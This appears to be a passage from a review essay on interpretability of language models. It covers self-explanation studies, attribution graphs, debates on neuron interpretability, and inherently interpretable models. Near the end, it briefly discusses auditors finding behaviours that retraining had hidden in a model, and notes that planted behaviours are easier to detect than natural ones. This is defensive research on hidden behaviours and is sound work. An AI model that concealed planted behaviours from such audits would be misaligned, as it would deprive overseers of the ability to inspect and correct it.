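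Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model's explanations of its own answers contain information that another model's explanations lack. They replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. These borrowed explanations did slightly worse in every family. The difference was largest for the GPT-5 models, where the share of the possible gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. They take this as evidence of privileged self-knowledge, but even for the GPT-5 models, roughly nine tenths of the benefit was available from a model with no access to the one under study.

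A model can also explain an answer by editing the question until it predicts that its own answer would change. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models more often make edits that actually change their decisions. Prompts that guided the model with a rationale produced edits that were smaller and closer to the evidence people would pick out, but less faithful. As in the study by Chen and colleagues, explanations that looked better to people were not more accurate about the model.

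### Predicting behaviour that nobody planted

Trivia questions and patient records are tidier than the requests people send to chatbots. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches real conversations for unexpected behaviour and investigates its causes. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. The function's parameters were named "max" and "min". When the investigating agent renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30 responses, so the names had caused most of the errors.

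Each such experiment provides a test question about whether the edit would change the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 the original conversations and asked it to predict the answers. In some conditions it could also use one of three tools that describe a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while processing a text. None of the tools improved its predictions. The result was the same with predictors from two other companies, and after another model had spent a night optimising how the predictor used the tools.

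The tools usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but did not connect them. For edits that changed the behaviour, one tool's output included an explicit statement that the relevant part of the prompt caused the behaviour in only 0.6% of cases. Attributions left a similar gap in the experiments with people.

Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to answer the same questions about themselves. The models improved considerably, even on kinds of prompt absent from their training, and became about as accurate as Opus 4.8 given only the conversation. But a different model trained on the same data predicted the target just as well as the target predicted itself, so this experiment gave no evidence of privileged self-knowledge. This result conflicts only mildly with that of Mayne and colleagues, who found a small advantage in written explanations, while Karvonen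 and colleagues looked for one in yes-or-no predictions. In both studies, another model could supply most of the useful information.

Training models to write open explanations worked less well than training them to predict. The resulting explanations helped weak predictors, but they misled strong ones because their confident, specific claims about edits were often wrong.

### Tracing the computation behind one answer

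Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the tools may have failed because activations alone do not contain causal relationships, and finding these requires access to the model's circuits. *Circuit Tracing*, by the AI company Anthropic (2025), introduced a method for finding them. The method produces an *attribution graph*, a diagram of the steps by which a model gets from one prompt to one output.

A language model processes text in layers. Attention moves information from earlier words to later ones, and between the attention steps there are blocks of *neurons*, simple units that each compute one number and add something to the model's running representation of the text. A graph of every neuron would be enormous, and researchers had long believed that most neurons mixed unrelated concepts. The method therefore works with substitutes:

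1. Train a second network to reproduce the output of the neuron blocks from a large set of *internal features*, few of which are active at once. Ideally, each stands for something recognisable, such as Texas or the idea of a capital city.
2. Run the original model on the prompt and record where its attention looked. Hold this attention pattern fixed, and add a correction for whatever the substitute network gets wrong, so that the output matches the original exactly.
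3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one. With attention fixed, this is a simple product of the feature's activation and a connection weight.
4. Remove the features and links that contribute little to the output, and group the remaining features by meaning.
5. Check the result by suppressing features in the original model and observing whether the output changes as the graph implies.

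A model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas and answers "Austin". The graph for this answer has a path from "Dallas" to features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to lead to "Austin". Unlike a list of important words, the graph shows an intermediate step, Texas, that is in neither the prompt nor the answer.

The graph describes only one prompt, and Anthropic's researchers distinguish it from a circuit that holds for all prompts. It takes the attention pattern as given, so it doesn't explain why the model attended to particular tokens. On another prompt, the pattern will differ, and the same two features may have a strong link, a weak one or none. The graph also omits inactive features, even if their inactivity affected the answer. The model's weights contain connections between features that are the same for every prompt, but many of these join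 features that are never active together, so a large weight may have no effect on any real text. Counting only connections between features that are often active together removes much of this irrelevant material, but the result then depends on which texts are used to measure how often that happens.

### Why graphs for different prompts are hard to merge

Model A, which outputs x₁·x₂, is a simple example of this difficulty. Let x₁ stand for the part of the computation that the method holds fixed. When x₁ is 1, the output equals x₂, so the graph has a link of strength 1 from x₂ to the output. When x₁ is −1, the link has strength −1. Averaging the two graphs removes the link, and averaging the absolute strengths keeps the link but loses its sign. A correct merged graph would have to include the condition under which each version applies.

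Merging graphs also requires that a unit mean the same thing in each one. In a table of loan applicants, the income column contains income in every row. Pixels have no such fixed meaning, so Hinns and Martens pooled pixel attributions by named parts of the image. The units inside a language model don't come with names, and researchers usually name them by reading the texts that activate them most. If a unit responds to song titles in one collection of texts and to dates in another, adding up its contributions across both gives a total that doesn't measure the effect of any one concept.

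Bolukbasi and colleagues gave an early warning of this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), a study of an early language model from Google. The sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in BERT often had an obvious theme, but the theme could change when the sentences came from a different dataset. The same was true of combinations of neurons. This happened partly because each dataset covers only a narrow slice of the sentences possible in English. Testing a neuron's description on held-out sentences, as Zhou and colleagues did with their rules, would not have shown that the description failed elsewhere if those sentences came from the same dataset.

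### Whether neurons keep their meaning

Findings from late 2026 suggest that far more neurons are interpretable than earlier work had found. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimates, from preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B, that about 90% of neurons have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and only 2 to 4% remain unexplained. The count treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

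Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that many apparently unrelated jobs have a common origin. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself", which contains neither sequence. Someone who saw only the "iy" and "do it yourself" examples would see no connection. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on how one counts weak activations and what one considers a single job.

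Shone and Dunlap reach a similar view in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, 2026) by looking at what a neuron contributes as well as what activates it. They describe a neuron that responds to prompts about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judging by its inputs, the neuron seems to mix two subjects, but in both cases its output promotes the word "John". An automatic description based on the inputs did not mention John.

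A neuron always adds the same list of numbers, multiplied by its activation, to the model's representation, so one can read this part of its role from the weights without running a prompt. Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that they kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is encouraging for merging explanations, but a neuron could still contribute one concept in some texts and another elsewhere.

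Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, come closest to merging explanations across prompts. They traced which earlier neurons caused each neuron's strong activations and which later neurons those activations affected, then grouped these small circuits into "modes". Most neurons in the model they studied, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. Exceptions can be easy to miss, such as a neuron associated with Colorado that has a rare second mode associated with tornadoes.

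An AI agent then wrote a description of each neuron, and another model used it to predict the neuron's behaviour. This model predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would be active in a passage, although the comparison passages were random, which makes the task easier. Tigges and colleagues also disabled a neuron and found that replacing its strong activations with ones simulated from the description repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The descriptions could also be used to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion words or word parts. This last test is the most relevant to the BERT illusion, because it showed that the descriptions worked on texts outside the collection.

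These tests measure global understanding, but only of one neuron at a time. Predicting the model's answer requires knowing how a large number of neurons act together, and that number grows with the size of the model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply by inneratom-ai (2026), measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token (a word or part of one) to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although these neurons generally represent related concepts. An explanation of one answer could therefore be too long for anyone to read, even if every neuron in it were easy to understand.

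Another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), returns to the choice of texts. One purpose of studying a model's mechanisms is to predict its behaviour in situations nobody has seen yet, and descriptions based on ordinary text may not apply to those situations.

Reading mechanisms from the weights avoids some of this dependence. Friedman and colleagues took a similar approach when they extracted their rules for GPT-2 small. In a companion article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a retrained model with the same neuron in the original, which helped an auditor find behaviours that the retraining had hidden. Their comparison answers a question about the whole model without averaging local explanations. But Karvonen and colleagues point out that narrow retraining leaves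 unusual traces that make planted behaviours easier to find than natural ones. The tools that failed in their experiment had previously succeeded on planted behaviours.

Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from five organisations, have replicated and extended attribution graphs. However, Anthropic's interpretability team, which introduced the graphs, has shifted its main aim from fully decomposing models to work with more immediate uses for safety, as Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). One such use is investigating particular incidents of unwanted behaviour, for which a good local explanation may be enough. Lindsey's stated reasons are mostly about urgency, so the change is not in itself evidence that full decomposition is impossible.

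### Models trained to be interpretable

All of these methods try to explain a model that developers trained without regard for explanation. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that this causes the problem, and that developers should build the units of explanation into the model from the start. They work at Guide Labs, which has trained such a model, Steerling-8B, with eight billion parameters.

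Steerling-8B's developers had no suitable list of concepts, so they built one. Their system extracted hundreds of millions of tags from documents, merged them into more than 33,000 concepts, and labelled over a trillion tokens of text with those concepts. In Steerling-8B, an extra component between the main network and the output expresses the representation in terms of the labelled concepts, and an additional channel carries information that the labels miss. The score for each possible output token is then exactly a sum of contributions, without the approximation that LIME or an attribution graph needs.

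The design also handles the ungrammatical sentences that SHAP creates by hiding words. Steerling-8B was trained to fill in masked words, so a sentence with a missing word is a normal input for it.

Adding the concept component seems to reduce performance only modestly. Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark results of open models of similar size, which used between 2 and 16 times as much computing power in training. In experiments across a thousandfold range of computing power, the reduction stayed about constant. Larger models also predicted the labelled concepts more accurately and passed more of each prediction through them.

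Each concept has a fixed direction in the model, so its effect on the output scores follows the same rule for every text. This largely removes the problem of units that change their meaning in this last step. In the step before it, a large neural network still determines from the text how active each concept is. A person can therefore know exactly how a concept affects the next word without being able to predict which concepts an unseen text will activate. The improvements that Madsen and colleagues report concern how the model uses its concepts, and forward simulation by people would be a separate test.
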